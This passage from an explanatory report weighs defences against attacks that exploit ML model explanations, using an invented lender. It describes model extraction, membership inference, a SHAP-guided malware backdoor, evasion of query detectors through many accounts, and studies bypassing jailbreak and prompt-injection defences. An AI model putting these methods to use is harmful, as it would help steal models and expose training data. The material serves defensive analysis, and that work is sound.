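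*Blacklight* (2022), by Li, Shan and colleagues, uses a faster comparison. It reduces each image to a set of hashes, or fingerprint, and rejects a query if its fingerprint overlaps too much with an earlier one. It doesn't group queries by account, so an attacker gains little by opening new accounts. In tests, it identified all eight attacks, often after a handful of queries.

These results did not hold up well against adaptive attacks. Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) showed in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* that an attacker can learn from the detector's rejections. They adapted six common attacks to do this, which raised the success rate against recent stateful defences, including Blacklight, from almost zero to almost 100% on several datasets, without an unreasonable number of queries.

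Researchers have since proposed new detectors, some of which reportedly reduce the success of this adaptive attack to zero. In *Mind the Gap*, Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025) compare the changes between successive queries instead of the queries themselves, reasoning that an attacker who makes the queries less alike still has to search for a way to change the original input. These results are encouraging, but researchers have had less time to design attacks specifically against these detectors.

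Near-duplicate detection can also help against membership inference when the service returns only labels, because the attacker may test thousands of altered versions of one record. It does little against the attack by Hamdache and colleagues, which uses a LIME explanation and needs only one query per person.

The lender would also have to decide how similar two applications may be. A fraudster might try ten different incomes to find one that leads to approval, while an honest broker might try ten loan amounts for a client. The distance between two applications can't reliably separate these cases, but the type of change might. Applicants can choose how much to borrow, but their income last year should not change between queries.

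### Short attacks that look like ordinary use

Explanations can remove the query patterns that these detectors rely on. An attacker who sees only decisions might copy a model by sending many closely spaced queries to find the decision boundary. If the service also provides counterfactual explanations, the attacker can submit realistic, unrelated applications, and the service returns a point on the other side of the boundary each time. The suspicious-looking inputs then appear in the service's answers instead of the attacker's queries.

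Aïvodji and colleagues made this point about their own attack, which used 1,000 queries or fewer in much of their work. In the strongest version, the attacker drew inputs from the same population as the training data. A broker who sent 1,000 such queries to attack the model would be hard to distinguish from one who had many clients.

DualCF, an attack by Wang and colleagues that Oksuz and colleagues review, resembles honest use in another way. The attacker submits an input, receives a counterfactual, then submits that counterfactual and receives a second one. The answers give information about both sides of the decision boundary, so the attacker's copy of the model improves faster than with one-sided counterfactuals. A refused loan applicant who reads "we would have approved you with lower debts" might well submit the lower figure to check. The lender should not treat that as an attack, because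 counterfactuals are meant to help people do this.

The shortest attacks may finish before a detector has enough data. PRADA needs more than 100 distances, while the *AUTOLYCUS* attack copied one small decision tree with 10 queries. In their survey of language models, Zhao and colleagues also describe increasingly efficient attacks that can extract a model's functionality before any defence responds. Lowering the minimum number of queries for detection would help only slightly, because a statistical test on ten queries reveals little about any user.

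A service also can't monitor queries to a copy of its model. *LoMime* (2026) describes an attack that extracts a surrogate model using only labels, then uses the surrogate to test whether people were in the training data. The extraction may take more queries than testing a few people directly, but later tests send no queries to the service and so don't appear in its logs. Under a quota of 1,000 queries a month, an investigator who needs 10,000 queries per person would take ten months to test each one. If the investigator instead spends a few months building a copy, they can test as many people as they like, although the results may be less accurate than tests on the lender's own model.

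### Attackers with many accounts

A Sybil attack, in which one attacker uses many accounts, weakens several of these controls at once. If the attacker divides 1,000 queries among 20 accounts, a 60-second delay per query makes the attack take 50 minutes instead of about 17 hours. Each account sends only 50 queries, which is well below a monthly quota of 1,000 and too few for PRADA to test.

Identity checks make it more expensive to get around delays by using many accounts. To make Q queries within a time T, with a delay of t per query, an attacker needs about n = Q·t/T accounts. For 1,000 queries in one hour with a 60-second delay, that means 17 accounts. If opening an account takes only an email address, 17 accounts cost almost nothing. If each requires a separate registered company, at $500 per company, they cost $8,500. The lender could also use company registrations and payment details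 to identify accounts that belong to the same person or company, and apply a single quota to them.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, a February 2026 post, Anthropic reported extraction on a much larger scale. It said that three other AI developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in order to train their own. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which would have been within the lender's monthly quota even if they had all taken place in one month. The figures are Anthropic's own, and developers have contested some accusations of this kind. The case concerns language-model answers in general, but spreading queries across many accounts would also work against a service that sells explanations.

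An attacker can get around identity checks by paying real customers to submit queries, using stolen accounts or buying access from a reseller. Strict checks also make it harder for small brokers to join, and they require the lender to store more personal data.

The lender could instead search for patterns across all accounts, as Blacklight does. This would expose an attacker who spreads similar queries over many brokers, but it would also cause new false alarms when an applicant asks two brokers to find them a loan, because both would submit nearly the same data.

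## Adding noise to explanations and scores

Query limits do little against an attacker who needs only two exact reports. The lender can also put less usable information into each report by altering the explanation before sending it. This doesn't change the model or its decisions.

### Clipping, masking, rounding and noise

Suppose an applicant's report gives SHAP values of −0.20 for debt, −0.10 for a short job history, +0.05 for income and +0.01 for postcode. The lender could alter these numbers in four ways:

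- Clipping limits extreme values. With a range of −0.15 to 0.15, the value for debt becomes −0.15.
- Masking sets small values to zero. With a threshold of 0.02, the value for postcode disappears.
- Rounding keeps only coarse steps, such as multiples of 0.05.
- Noise adds a random number to each value, usually from a normal distribution, so −0.10 might become −0.12.

A dishonest broker could still work out the weights of a linear model if the lender only clipped and masked the SHAP values. The broker could choose two applications whose SHAP values all lie between the masking threshold and the clipping limit, so the lender would send every value unaltered. Rounding and noise make the calculation less exact.

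Clipping and masking are more useful against membership inference, where unusually large values or a pattern of small ones can reveal that a record was in the training data. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested this on image classifiers with 15 explanation methods. The attack used only explanations. The researchers trained a stand-in model, computed explanations for images inside and outside its training set, and trained a second model to tell the two groups apart.

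For methods without adjustable settings, such as plain gradients, they clipped the values, masked the small ones and then added noise. For methods with settings, such as LIME and SHAP, they searched for settings that leaked less information. LIME and SHAP score patches of pixels in images, and using fewer patches gave the attacker less information.

Before the changes, the attack identified 28.8% of the training images in a traffic-sign dataset from SHAP explanations, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Afterwards, it identified 0.3%. For LIME the share fell from 21.5% to 0.1%, but for Integrated Gradients it fell only from 43.5% to 15.9%. Overall, Ben Hmida and colleagues report that leakage fell by 46.5% to 95%, with an average utility loss of at most 3.3%.

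"Utility" here means stability, or how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. A service that returned the same explanation for every image would get a perfect score. The researchers also tried measuring how well explanations matched the model's behaviour, but dropped this measure because its scale varied widely between methods. The 3.3% figure therefore doesn't measure whether the altered explanations were still correct.

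Noise also seems to provide most of the protection. In a test of different combinations on two gradient-based methods, noise alone cut the attack's success rate from 5.5% to 0.13% on one method and from 6.6% to zero on the other. The full sequence cut it to zero and 0.13%, respectively. Masking alone worked about as well against the attack but made the explanations much less stable. Ben Hmida and colleagues chose their settings by testing them against their own attack, so a different attack might recover more. They acknowledge that the defence has no formal guarantee.

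### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy provides a formal guarantee. Take a randomised procedure A, such as training a model, and two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every possible result O,

Pr[A(D) = O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) = O]

No result can then be more than e^ε times as likely with a person's record as without it. This factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1 and 2,981 when ε is 8.

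The same factor limits membership inference. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker can identify a given training record with a probability of at most e^ε × 0.1%, which is 0.27% when ε is 1. When ε is 8, the formula allows practically any success rate, so an operator that advertises differential privacy should also state its ε.

The usual way to train a model with differential privacy is DP-SGD, which limits each record's influence on every training step and adds noise. Ben Hmida and colleagues compared their defence with DP-SGD at ε values of 8 to 10. DP-SGD often reduced leakage about as much as their defence did, but it lowered the models' utility by 2.5% to 10%. It also failed for some explanation methods. For Anchors, which explains a decision through if-then rules, the attack's success on CIFAR-100 rose from 43% to 62% when the model was trained with DP-SGD. This doesn't contradict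 the privacy guarantee, which is weak at such a high ε.

An explanation that uses only a differentially private model keeps the model's privacy guarantee for the training records. But LIME and SHAP often also use a set of reference records, such as to calculate averages, and private training doesn't protect those. *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (Patel, Shokri and Zick, 2020) proposes algorithms that protect the reference records too. The algorithms search for the smallest privacy budget (the total ε spent) that still produces an accurate explanation.

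Oksuz and colleagues stress that a privacy guarantee for training records does not protect the model's confidentiality or the data of the person who asks for an explanation. The lender's model learns how much weight to give debt from 40,000 borrowers, and that weight barely depends on any one of them. The lender could publish every parameter of a privately trained model without breaking the guarantee, and a competitor could then copy the model.

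An applicant's own data is unprotected because the applicant need not be in the training set. A thief who reconstructs an applicant's income from her SHAP values learns nothing about past borrowers. To protect her with the same formula, the lender would have to make her report look much like anyone else's, and it would no longer explain the lender's decision. A workable guarantee would have to specify which differences to hide, such as income differences of up to $5,000. Oksuz and colleagues list this as an open problem.

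### XRand and the most important features

*XRAND* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2023) applies differential privacy to a different secret, the features that matter most to a model. It defends against a backdoor attack by Severi and colleagues, who summed SHAP values over many files to find the features that a malware detector most associates with harmless software. They then combined some of these features into a trigger. The attacker hides the trigger in harmless files that the detector's owner collects for training, so the retrained detector also accepts malware containing the trigger.

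XRand works in three steps:

1. It adds up the SHAP values over the owner's own data, ranks the features and selects the top k for protection.
2. It leaves each of these features in place or swaps it with one of the next τ features in the ranking, at random. It favours swaps that make the explanations less wrong.
3. For each file that a customer submits, it adjusts the SHAP values to follow the new ranking, while keeping the explanation as close to the model's behaviour as it can.

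A top feature stays in place with probability

p = exp(β) / (exp(β) + τ − 1)

where β controls how strongly XRand favours the true ranking. If τ is 10 and exp(β) is 9, then p = 9/18 = 0.5. If exp(β) is 81, then p = 81/90 = 0.9.

The privacy budget ε limits β. Suppose a feature has ten equally good replacements. If it stays with probability p = 0.5, each replacement has a 5% chance, so the feature is ten times as likely to stay as to be swapped for any particular one. That ratio corresponds to an ε of about 2.3, since e^2.3 is about 10. With p = 0.9, the ratio is 90 to 1 and ε is about 4.5. The ε values add up over the top features, so protecting ten of them would take a total ε of about 23 with p = 0.5, or 45 with p = 0.9.

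Nguyen and colleagues used much smaller budgets. In one experiment they protected ten features, with τ set to 50 and a total ε of 1. If XRand divides this budget equally, each top feature stays in place at most about 2% of the time. A smaller ε therefore hides the true ranking better. A larger τ lets features move further down the list, which gives the attacker more candidates but makes the explanation less accurate. An attacker who knows the settings can still infer that the ten real top features are somewhere in the first 60.

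XRand worked well against the attack it was designed for. When attackers had poisoned 1% of the training data, 77.8% of malware with the trigger got past a detector built from decision trees. With XRand at an ε of 1, this fell to 10.2%. For a neural network, XRand reduced the attack's success rate to 5.3% at an ε of 10.

Nguyen and colleagues measured the quality of the explanations by removing the top 20% of features and recording how much the model's output changed. XRand's explanations did about as well as the original SHAP values. But the detectors used 2,351 features, so the top 20% is about 470 features. Most swaps within the first 60 places would probably leave the same features in that group and so would hardly affect the test's result.

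The lender's model uses only 20 features, and the lender must tell refused applicants the main reasons. If XRand swapped debt with a minor factor, the applicant would get a false reason, which would probably breach the lender's legal duty. XRand suits a service with thousands of features and no such duty. Oksuz and colleagues point out that XRand's published tests cover backdoor attacks, not extraction, membership inference or inversion.

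### Noise against evasion and extraction

Noise can also make explanations less useful for evasion. The DAIS summary, which comes from the same institutions as the attacks by Quan and colleagues, describes its differential-privacy defence as provable. The defence aims to minimise how much an explanation helps an attacker estimate a gradient. The summary says the defence reduces this advantage while keeping explanations faithful, but gives no figures, value of ε or description of the mechanism. The 2022 paper by Quan and colleagues lists only attacks and analyses of attacks as its contributions, so nobody outside the project can check the claims about the defence from these two documents.

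The geometry of gradients suggests that such a defence needs a lot of noise. Because random noise in a large image is almost perpendicular to the gradient, noise r times as long as the gradient leaves an angle θ between the noisy explanation and the true gradient, where

cos θ ≈ 1/√(1 + r²)

When the added noise is three times as long as the gradient, the noisy explanation still has a cosine of 0.32 with the true gradient. For a model with 150,000 input numbers, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.003, so the attacker's direction is about 100 times better aligned with the gradient than a random guess. A person looking at the noisy explanation as an image would probably see mostly static.

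Slightly altering explanations can also fail to prevent model extraction. Yan and colleagues, whose work Oksuz and colleagues review, trained copies of image classifiers on both predictions and explanations. They then altered the explanations with a simple method that shifts each number slightly in a calculated direction. The copies' accuracy changed by only 0.49 percentage points on a set of house-number photographs and 0.65 on CIFAR-10. Evidently, either the altered explanations still contained most of what the attack used, or the attack had gained little from explanations in the first place. To tell which, an operator would need to know the accuracy of a copy trained on predictions alone.

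Private counterfactuals have done better. Ezzeddine and colleagues built differential privacy into the program that generates counterfactuals. In their tests, which Oksuz and colleagues also review, copies trained with private counterfactuals were little better than copies trained without counterfactuals, and the private counterfactuals kept some of their usefulness. Differential privacy doesn't guarantee this protection against extraction, for the same reason it doesn't keep the lender's weights secret.

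Noise in a counterfactual can do more harm to an applicant than noise in a SHAP value. Suppose the model would approve her if she reduced her debts to $14,200, and the lender adds noise with a standard deviation of $1,000 to that figure. About half the time, the letter will name a figure above $14,200, and she could pay down her debts as advised and still be refused. The lender could avoid this by only lowering the figure, but she might then pay off more than she needed to.

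### Noise in scores

Attackers can also learn from the scores that accompany an explanation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, propose adding noise to the scores sent to accounts that a detector has flagged, while other customers get exact scores. This gives the operator an alternative to slowing or closing a suspicious account.

Caliber adds normally distributed noise to the model's logits, one for each class. The same amount of noise affects models differently, because it changes the predicted class only when it outweighs the gap between the top two logits. Caliber therefore measures noise relative to this gap:

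v = σ²/S²

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and S is the median gap over a set of test inputs. Accuracy falls along a similar S-shaped curve for many models when plotted against v. The operator can choose an accuracy for flagged accounts and use the curve to find the noise needed. With a curve fitted to each model, the average relative error was between 0.6% and 1.4%.

Adding noise to a model's scores also made copies trained on those scores less accurate. An image classifier had an accuracy of 64.0%, and copies trained on its exact scores reached about 60%. When Caliber's noise reduced the accuracy of the scores to 47.2%, the copies reached 49% to 52%. The copies were more accurate than the noisy scores because training on many images averages out some of the noise. A milder setting, which kept 95% of the original accuracy, barely affected the copies.

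Wang and colleagues also tested language models that learned from a teacher model's scores on multiple-choice questions. Training on exact scores improved three smaller student models by 3.1 to 7.0 percentage points. When the teacher kept 75% of its accuracy, the two larger students gained nothing from about 12,000 queries, but the smallest still gained 2.3 points.

At that setting, an honest customer whose account the detector flags also loses a quarter of the service's accuracy. The lender couldn't use the method for real loan decisions, since it would approve or refuse some applicants at random. At most, the lender could use it for the hypothetical applications that brokers submit. Wang and colleagues advise against using the method in safety-critical services.

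Protecting only the scores leaves the explanations exposed. MemGuard, an earlier defence, alters scores to mislead membership inference attacks. Oksuz and colleagues report that the explanation-guided attack in *Please Tell Me More* still had an AUC of 0.87 to 0.89 against MemGuard, because it did not change the explanations. Adding noise only to the explanations is not enough either, because an attacker can derive cleaner ones from exact predictions.

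### Averaging the noise away

If the service adds fresh noise to every answer, an attacker can repeat a query and average the results. Averaging n answers reduces the standard deviation of the noise from σ to σ/√n. With 100 repeats, noise of 0.05 in a SHAP value falls to about 0.005.

Wang and colleagues measured how this affects a copied image classifier. Without the defence, the copy's accuracy was 60.5%.

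| Queries per image | Remaining noise | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 71% | 54.3% |
| 4 | 50% | 56.9% |
| 8 | 35% | 59.2% |
| 16 | 25% | 60.4% |

Sixteen queries per image almost completely undid the defence. The attacker still needs 16 times as many queries, which helps if the operator also sets a query quota.

The operator can prevent simple averaging by adding the same noise each time a query is repeated. One version of Caliber does this by computing the noise from the input, and the copy's accuracy then stayed at 50.3% even with 16 queries per image. The calculation should also include a secret key, or an attacker who knows the method could compute the noise and subtract it. The noise must also be the same for every account, or an attacker could average the answers from 20 accounts. XRand instead chooses its swaps once and keeps them permanently.

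With differential privacy, the operator can limit the total privacy loss across answers, measured by ε. If each answer has fresh noise and an ε of 0.1, the simplest accounting rule adds the ε values, so 50 answers have a total ε of 5. Once the total reaches the limit, the operator has to stop answering or reuse old answers.

Even with fixed noise, an attacker can get new noise by changing the input slightly. For example, a broker could raise an applicant's income one dollar at a time, which would hardly change the true SHAP values. Near-duplicate detection could help, as could rounding incomes to the nearest $1,000 before calculating both the explanation and its noise.

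An attacker who wants to copy the model, rather than get one exact answer, can combine noisy reports on completely different applications. For the lender's linear model, each pair of noisy SHAP reports gives a rough estimate of all 20 weights. With a quota of 50 reports a month, a broker could average the estimates from 25 pairs, which would cut the error to a fifth of one pair's. Fixing the noise for each application doesn't prevent this, because every application is new. Wang and colleagues prove a minimum number of queries for recovering the exact scores of a single input, but say this doesn't limit the extraction of a whole model. XRand's permanent swaps would not average out, but honest customers would keep getting the same wrong ranking.

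### The trade-off between faithfulness and leakage

A faithful explanation correctly describes how the model reached its output, so it has to contain information about the model. For a linear model, exact SHAP values reveal the weights, and any change that hides the weights also makes the values less accurate.

A faithful explanation can reveal whether a record was in the training data because many models behave differently on the records they learned from. If a model behaved the same way on training records and new ones, even an exact explanation would not help with membership inference.

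The level of detail in an explanation is a poor guide to risk by itself, although the literature often treats it as one. *A Survey of Privacy-Preserving Model Explanations* (2024) argues that more detailed explanations increase the risk to people's data, but does not measure the effect. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick measured it for membership inference and found that gradient-based explanations leaked a significant amount. Methods that vary the input resisted the attack better but, according to Ben Hmida and colleagues' summary of the results, gave poorer explanations. However, Quan and colleagues later used LIME, one of these methods, to infer membership on CIFAR-10 with 74% accuracy, so part of the apparent trade-off between privacy and explanation quality may have come from the weakness of the first attack.

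Ben Hmida and colleagues found that reducing leakage affected stability differently depending on the explanation method. For ProtoDash, which explains a decision by showing similar examples, the settings that leaked less on CIFAR-10 also made the explanations less stable. For SHAP and LIME, they could reduce leakage with almost no loss of stability. But an explanation can be stable and still wrong, so the effect on faithfulness remains unmeasured.

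For extraction, the evidence comes mainly from private counterfactuals, where reducing leakage also made the advice less useful, and from Caliber, which measured the trade-off for scores. An operator that adds noise should measure the attacker's success and the faithfulness of the explanations in the same test. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Allana and Dara added noise to feature attributions to defend against attacks that infer a person's private attributes, and measured the attack's success, the faithfulness of the explanations and the usefulness of the model together.

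## Testing a combined defence, and why none is foolproof

No single control covers all five acquisition paths, so Oksuz and colleagues advise operators to combine controls to suit the paths in their own service. The lender then has to test the whole combination, because controls that work on their own can fail when combined.

### A combined defence for the lender

The table assigns controls from the previous sections to each path and lists what an attacker could still do.

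| Acquisition path | Controls | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Released by the service | Brokers' software receives decisions only. Refused applicants get written reasons, without SHAP values, after an identity check. | Applicants can share their letters, and a fraudster learns which figures to falsify. |
| Derived by the attacker | One quota of 1,000 decisions a month per company, identity checks, staff review of suspicious accounts | A competitor can train a surrogate model on the decisions and its own loan records. |
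| Leaked from another person's report | A login to read letters, encryption, access logs, early deletion of stored SHAP values | A thief can take a letter that the applicant has downloaded or forwarded. |
| Obtained through privileged access | Permissions by role, work on the lender's own machines, removal of permissions when people change jobs | An authorised developer can copy the parameters. |
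| Published explanation of the whole model | A description in words, and no decision tree unless it passes a leakage test | The lender can't withdraw a tree after publishing it. |

The measure in the first row gives the most protection for the least trouble, because it removes the SHAP values that the shortest attacks need. If letters in the EU also state what would have led to approval, a broker with many refused clients could still collect a useful set of points near the decision boundary.

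The lender deliberately leaves out noise, which could give an applicant a false reason, and homomorphic encryption, which would keep it from monitoring queries.

The widest gap is in the second row, because the lender can't stop making decisions. One company could collect 12,000 decisions in a year without exceeding its quota. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that recent black-box evasion attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which is within one month's quota.

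### How layers combine

Suppose two controls on the same path each stop 90% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share of attacks that gets past both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If both controls fail against exactly the same attacks, 10% get through and the second control adds nothing. Between these cases, the share is

0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.09ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the two controls' failures, from 0 (independent) to 1 (they always fail together). At a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% of attacks get through.

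Delays, quotas and query detectors are often all vulnerable to attackers with many accounts, so adding a fourth control of the same kind would help little. The lender therefore applies its quota to each company rather than each account. A letter without numbers has a different weakness, because an attacker who opens more accounts still gets no SHAP values from it.

The lender can measure the overlap by testing the second control on the attacks that got past the first. If 100 of 1,000 attacks pass the first control and 60 of those also pass the second, 6% of the 1,000 get through. Testing the two controls separately and multiplying their pass rates would have given an estimate of 1%.

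Even an accurate attack success rate of 1% can be misleading, because attackers can try again. With a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If success depends on the method instead of luck, an attacker who finds a working method can reuse it.

Multiplying also makes sense only for controls that an attacker must get past in sequence. The five acquisition paths are alternatives, so the attacker takes the easiest. In the earlier invented example of marginal leakage, a competitor's copy reached 93% fidelity with explanations and 84% without them. Even perfect control over the explanations would only reduce the copy's fidelity to 84%.

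### MemGuard and the gap between outputs

Protecting one of a model's outputs can leave another unprotected. MemGuard, for example, defends against membership inference by altering the model's scores so that an attacker's classifier, which uses them to separate training records from others, does little better than guessing. It doesn't change the predicted label or any explanation released with the scores.

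In *Please Tell Me More*, Liu and colleagues tested MemGuard against their explanation-guided attack on CIFAR-100 images. MemGuard lowered the attack's AUC only from about 0.94 to between 0.872 (with LIME) and 0.885 (with SmoothGrad). It reduced confident identifications more. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found 2.3% to 2.6% of the training images, roughly half as many as without the defence.

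Liu and colleagues attribute the result to the unprotected explanations. This is plausible, but their experiments can't confirm it because one of the four necessary runs is missing.

| AUC on CIFAR-100 | Attack without explanations | Attack with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.935 | 0.938–0.940 |
| MemGuard | Not tested | 0.872–0.885 |

Without MemGuard, the version of the attack that used no explanations did almost as well by this measure. If that version also works against MemGuard, much of the weakness comes from letting an attacker query many altered copies of one image, and hiding the attribution maps might not stop the attack.

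### Testing the combination

The lender should therefore extend its test of marginal leakage by running each attack four times, once for each combination of with or without explanations and with or without the defence. It should decide beforehand what would count as a failure. A competitor can already predict many of the lender's decisions with a model trained on the competitor's own loans, so the lender might set the limit at a copy that predicts them five percentage points better than that model.

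The attack used as the baseline, without explanations, has to be strong. Liu and colleagues combined their method with LiRA, which compares the target with many models trained with and without a given record. When the attacker trained 16 such models for CIFAR-10, adding explanations raised the share of training images found from 1.1% to 2.6%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With 256 models, the share rose from 7.2% to 8.3%. Testing against only the weaker attacker would suggest that explanations more than double the risk. The stronger attacker gains only about 15% from them, but finds far more images with or without them.

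Testers also need to use all the outputs together. Another attack in the same study tracks how the loss on an image (a measure of the model's error) changes while the attacker trains an imitation of the target. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this attack alone found 5.8% of the CIFAR-100 training images, and the explanation-guided attack found 5.2% with SmoothGrad. Together they found 16.3%, more than the sum of the two, probably because weak evidence from each source was enough when combined. The lender's testers should have the decisions, a collection of refusal letters and anything the lender has published, and should be free to combine them.

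The testers should know everything about the defence, including the quotas and alarm thresholds, except the passwords and secret keys. They should be free to change their attack after each failure. An attacker may not need the lender's own data. When Liu and colleagues gave the attacker images from a different source than the training data, the attack on CIFAR-10 found 1.0% of the training images instead of 1.2%. Loan records from another lender would be a realistic starting point.

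For extraction, the lender should repeat the test with one, five and 20 accounts, some belonging to different companies. Oksuz and colleagues recommend plotting the copy's fidelity against the number of queries, since the final fidelity alone doesn't show whether explanations saved ten queries or a million. They also favour measuring fidelity on inputs drawn evenly from the whole range of possible values, as Khouna and colleagues did. A copy can match the model on ordinary applicants but miss rare branches of a decision tree, where a fraudster might find an undeserved approval.

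A membership-inference attack with a modest average score can still expose some people. In a study that Oksuz and colleagues review, Pawelczyk and colleagues tested attacks that measure how far each record is from its counterfactual. On HELOC, a dataset of applications for home-equity credit, one version had an AUC of only 0.679. Yet it found 5.13% of the training records at a false-positive rate of 1%, about five times as many as guessing would. Several tests on other datasets gave results close to random guessing. The lender should also check which borrowers the attack finds, because unusual records tend to leak more.

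The same test should measure how the defence affects honest users. The lender could replay a month of real traffic and count the brokers it wrongly flagged, the decisions it delayed and the hours its staff spent on reviews. It should look separately at brokers with unusual clients, and check whether each letter names the factors that mattered most. Turning off one control at a time would show which ones inconvenience customers without making any attack less successful.

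### Why no defence is foolproof

A defender has to commit to a defence first, so an attacker can study it before choosing how to attack. Researchers acting as attackers have repeatedly broken published defences, mostly ones against evasion.

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting altered inputs. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand white-box attacks, but none came with a mathematical proof, and seven relied on making gradients useless to the attacker. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 13 more defences.

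Defences for language models followed the same pattern. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed 12 defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads). Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

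| Study | Defences examined | Defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner (2017) | 10 | 10 |
| Athalye and colleagues (2018) | 9 | 6 completely, 1 partly |
| Tramèr and colleagues (2020) | 13 | 13 |
| Nasr and colleagues (2025) | 12 | 12, most with a success rate above 90% |

These counts don't give a failure rate for defences in general. For instance, Tramèr and colleagues chose their 13 defences as instructive examples. The 2018 figure is less selective because it covers one conference's unproven defences of this type. None of the four studies tested defences for explanations, but adaptive attacks have also defeated related controls, such as near-duplicate detectors and noise that changes with every answer.

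Vassilev and colleagues similarly conclude in the NIST report that many recent defences against evasion failed against stronger attacks. According to Nextgov's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025), Vassilev also said there are theoretical limits on how strong current mitigations can be.

Testing doesn't remove the attacker's advantage, because a test covers only the attacks that somebody tried. The designers of the 13 defences broken in 2020 had tried their own adaptive attacks but missed the ones that worked, so the lender has good reason to hire outside testers. Even then, if 100 attempts all fail, the true success rate of that kind of attack could be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence), and the result gives no information about other kinds.

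Real attackers may not use the methods that researchers test. The NIST report describes a study of a commercial phishing-webpage detector that passed 4,600 uncertain cases to human analysts. The researchers found 100 deliberate evasions among them that used simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images. A fraudster may likewise forge a payslip rather than use SHAP values.

The lender also has to answer honest queries that look like hostile ones. Suppose a competitor acting as a broker submits real applications from people who want a loan, and saves the decisions to train a copy of the model. If its queries have the same statistical pattern as honest brokers' queries, any detector that relies on that pattern will flag both groups at the same rate, so catching 90% of such attackers would mean flagging 90% of honest brokers. Only outside information, such as who owns the company,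 could separate them.

Finally, access controls don't fix the model's own weaknesses. Vassilev and colleagues cite research that found that whether an evasion attack developed on a surrogate model also works on the target depends mainly on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the surrogate is. Quotas and encryption don't change either factor.

### Are system-level controls the most effective protection?

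System-level controls are easy to add and cover more of the acquisition paths than any other kind, so it makes sense to start with them. To show that they are also the most effective, someone would have to compare them with the alternatives under the same attack and with a similar burden on honest users.

Liu and colleagues made part of such a comparison. They tested their attack against MemGuard and against DP-SGD, a model-level defence, using CIFAR-100 and Grad-CAM explanations in both tests.

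| Defence | Training images found at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Balanced accuracy of the attack (guessing gives 50%) | Loss of model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 78.3% | None |
| MemGuard | 2.4% | 77.5% | None |
| DP-SGD, ε = 200,000 | 0.2% | 54.4% | 11.3 points |
| DP-SGD, ε = 100 | 0.1% | 50.6% | 34.7 points |

The model-level defence protected the training data far better, but it made the service much worse. Even at an ε of 200,000, which is too high to give a meaningful privacy guarantee, the explanations were no more informative than the output of a filter that marks the edges in a picture without using the model. An operator that needs accurate decisions and useful explanations could hardly accept either DP-SGD setting.

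Neither this study nor Ben Hmida and colleagues' comparison of DP-SGD with altered explanations tested access restrictions, quotas or delays, so neither can settle the claim about system-level controls.

Access control, query limits and auditing have less evidence behind them than several other defences. Access control lacks experiments, and Oksuz and colleagues class the evidence for the other two as partial or indirect, while they cite both proofs and experiments for differentially private training. The lack of experiments doesn't make access control weak, because its simplest effect, withholding information, needs no experiment to confirm.

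The ranking of the three levels also changes with the threat.

| Threat | System-level | Explanation-level | Model-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the model | Can cut off the supply of explanations, but an attacker can still learn from decisions | Private counterfactuals helped in one set of tests, while a simple alteration of explanations barely did | Private training doesn't prevent copying |
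| Evasion | Slows attacks that need many queries | Little published evidence | Offers the defences that have held up best, at a cost in accuracy |
| Membership inference | Weak against attacks that need one query per person | Large reductions in tests, without a guarantee | Differential privacy gives a guarantee if ε is small |
| Reconstructing an applicant's data from a stolen report | Protects the report directly until the applicant shares it | Leaving out the numbers helps, but coarse rounding did not | Private training doesn't protect the applicant |

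The entry on evasion follows the NIST report. Vassilev and colleagues name three types of defence that have proven resilient, including training on attacked inputs and methods that certify robustness. All three work on the model itself. They warn that each defence involves a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. In a presentation, Vassilev says that an operator also can't maximise explainability and robustness at the same time.

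Some of the disagreement is about how to classify defences. Replacing 20 SHAP values with the names of four factors is a system-level control because it determines what the service returns, but it also changes the explanation. This step provides much of the protection in the lender's design, so counting it as an explanation-level defence would make system-level controls look noticeably less effective.

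Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no defence is uniformly effective, and the table above supports this conclusion. Zhao and colleagues describe the defences against model extraction as fragmented, each with strengths and limitations, which makes it hard for practitioners to choose. To make comparison easier, Oksuz and colleagues propose a benchmark that would fix the task and the attacker's knowledge and vary only what the service returns, from labels alone to scores, feature attributions and counterfactuals. Adding quotas and attackers with several accounts to the benchmark would properly test whether any defence is uniformly effective.

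Until someone runs that test, the claim is sound advice about where to start, but the ranking it implies is unproven. The lender should first stop sending numbers that no outsider needs, because this costs little and removes the attacks that need the fewest queries. Spending more on quotas and monitoring makes sense if it mainly worries about attackers who must send many queries. If it worries more about exposing its 40,000 past borrowers, or about the model approving falsified applications, the money would probably be better spent on the model itself.

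## How more robust models would change the need for these controls

The controls around the lender's model make its weaknesses harder to find but don't remove them. If the model resisted attack, an attacker would gain less from knowing how it works, and the lender could worry less about what the model's explanations reveal.

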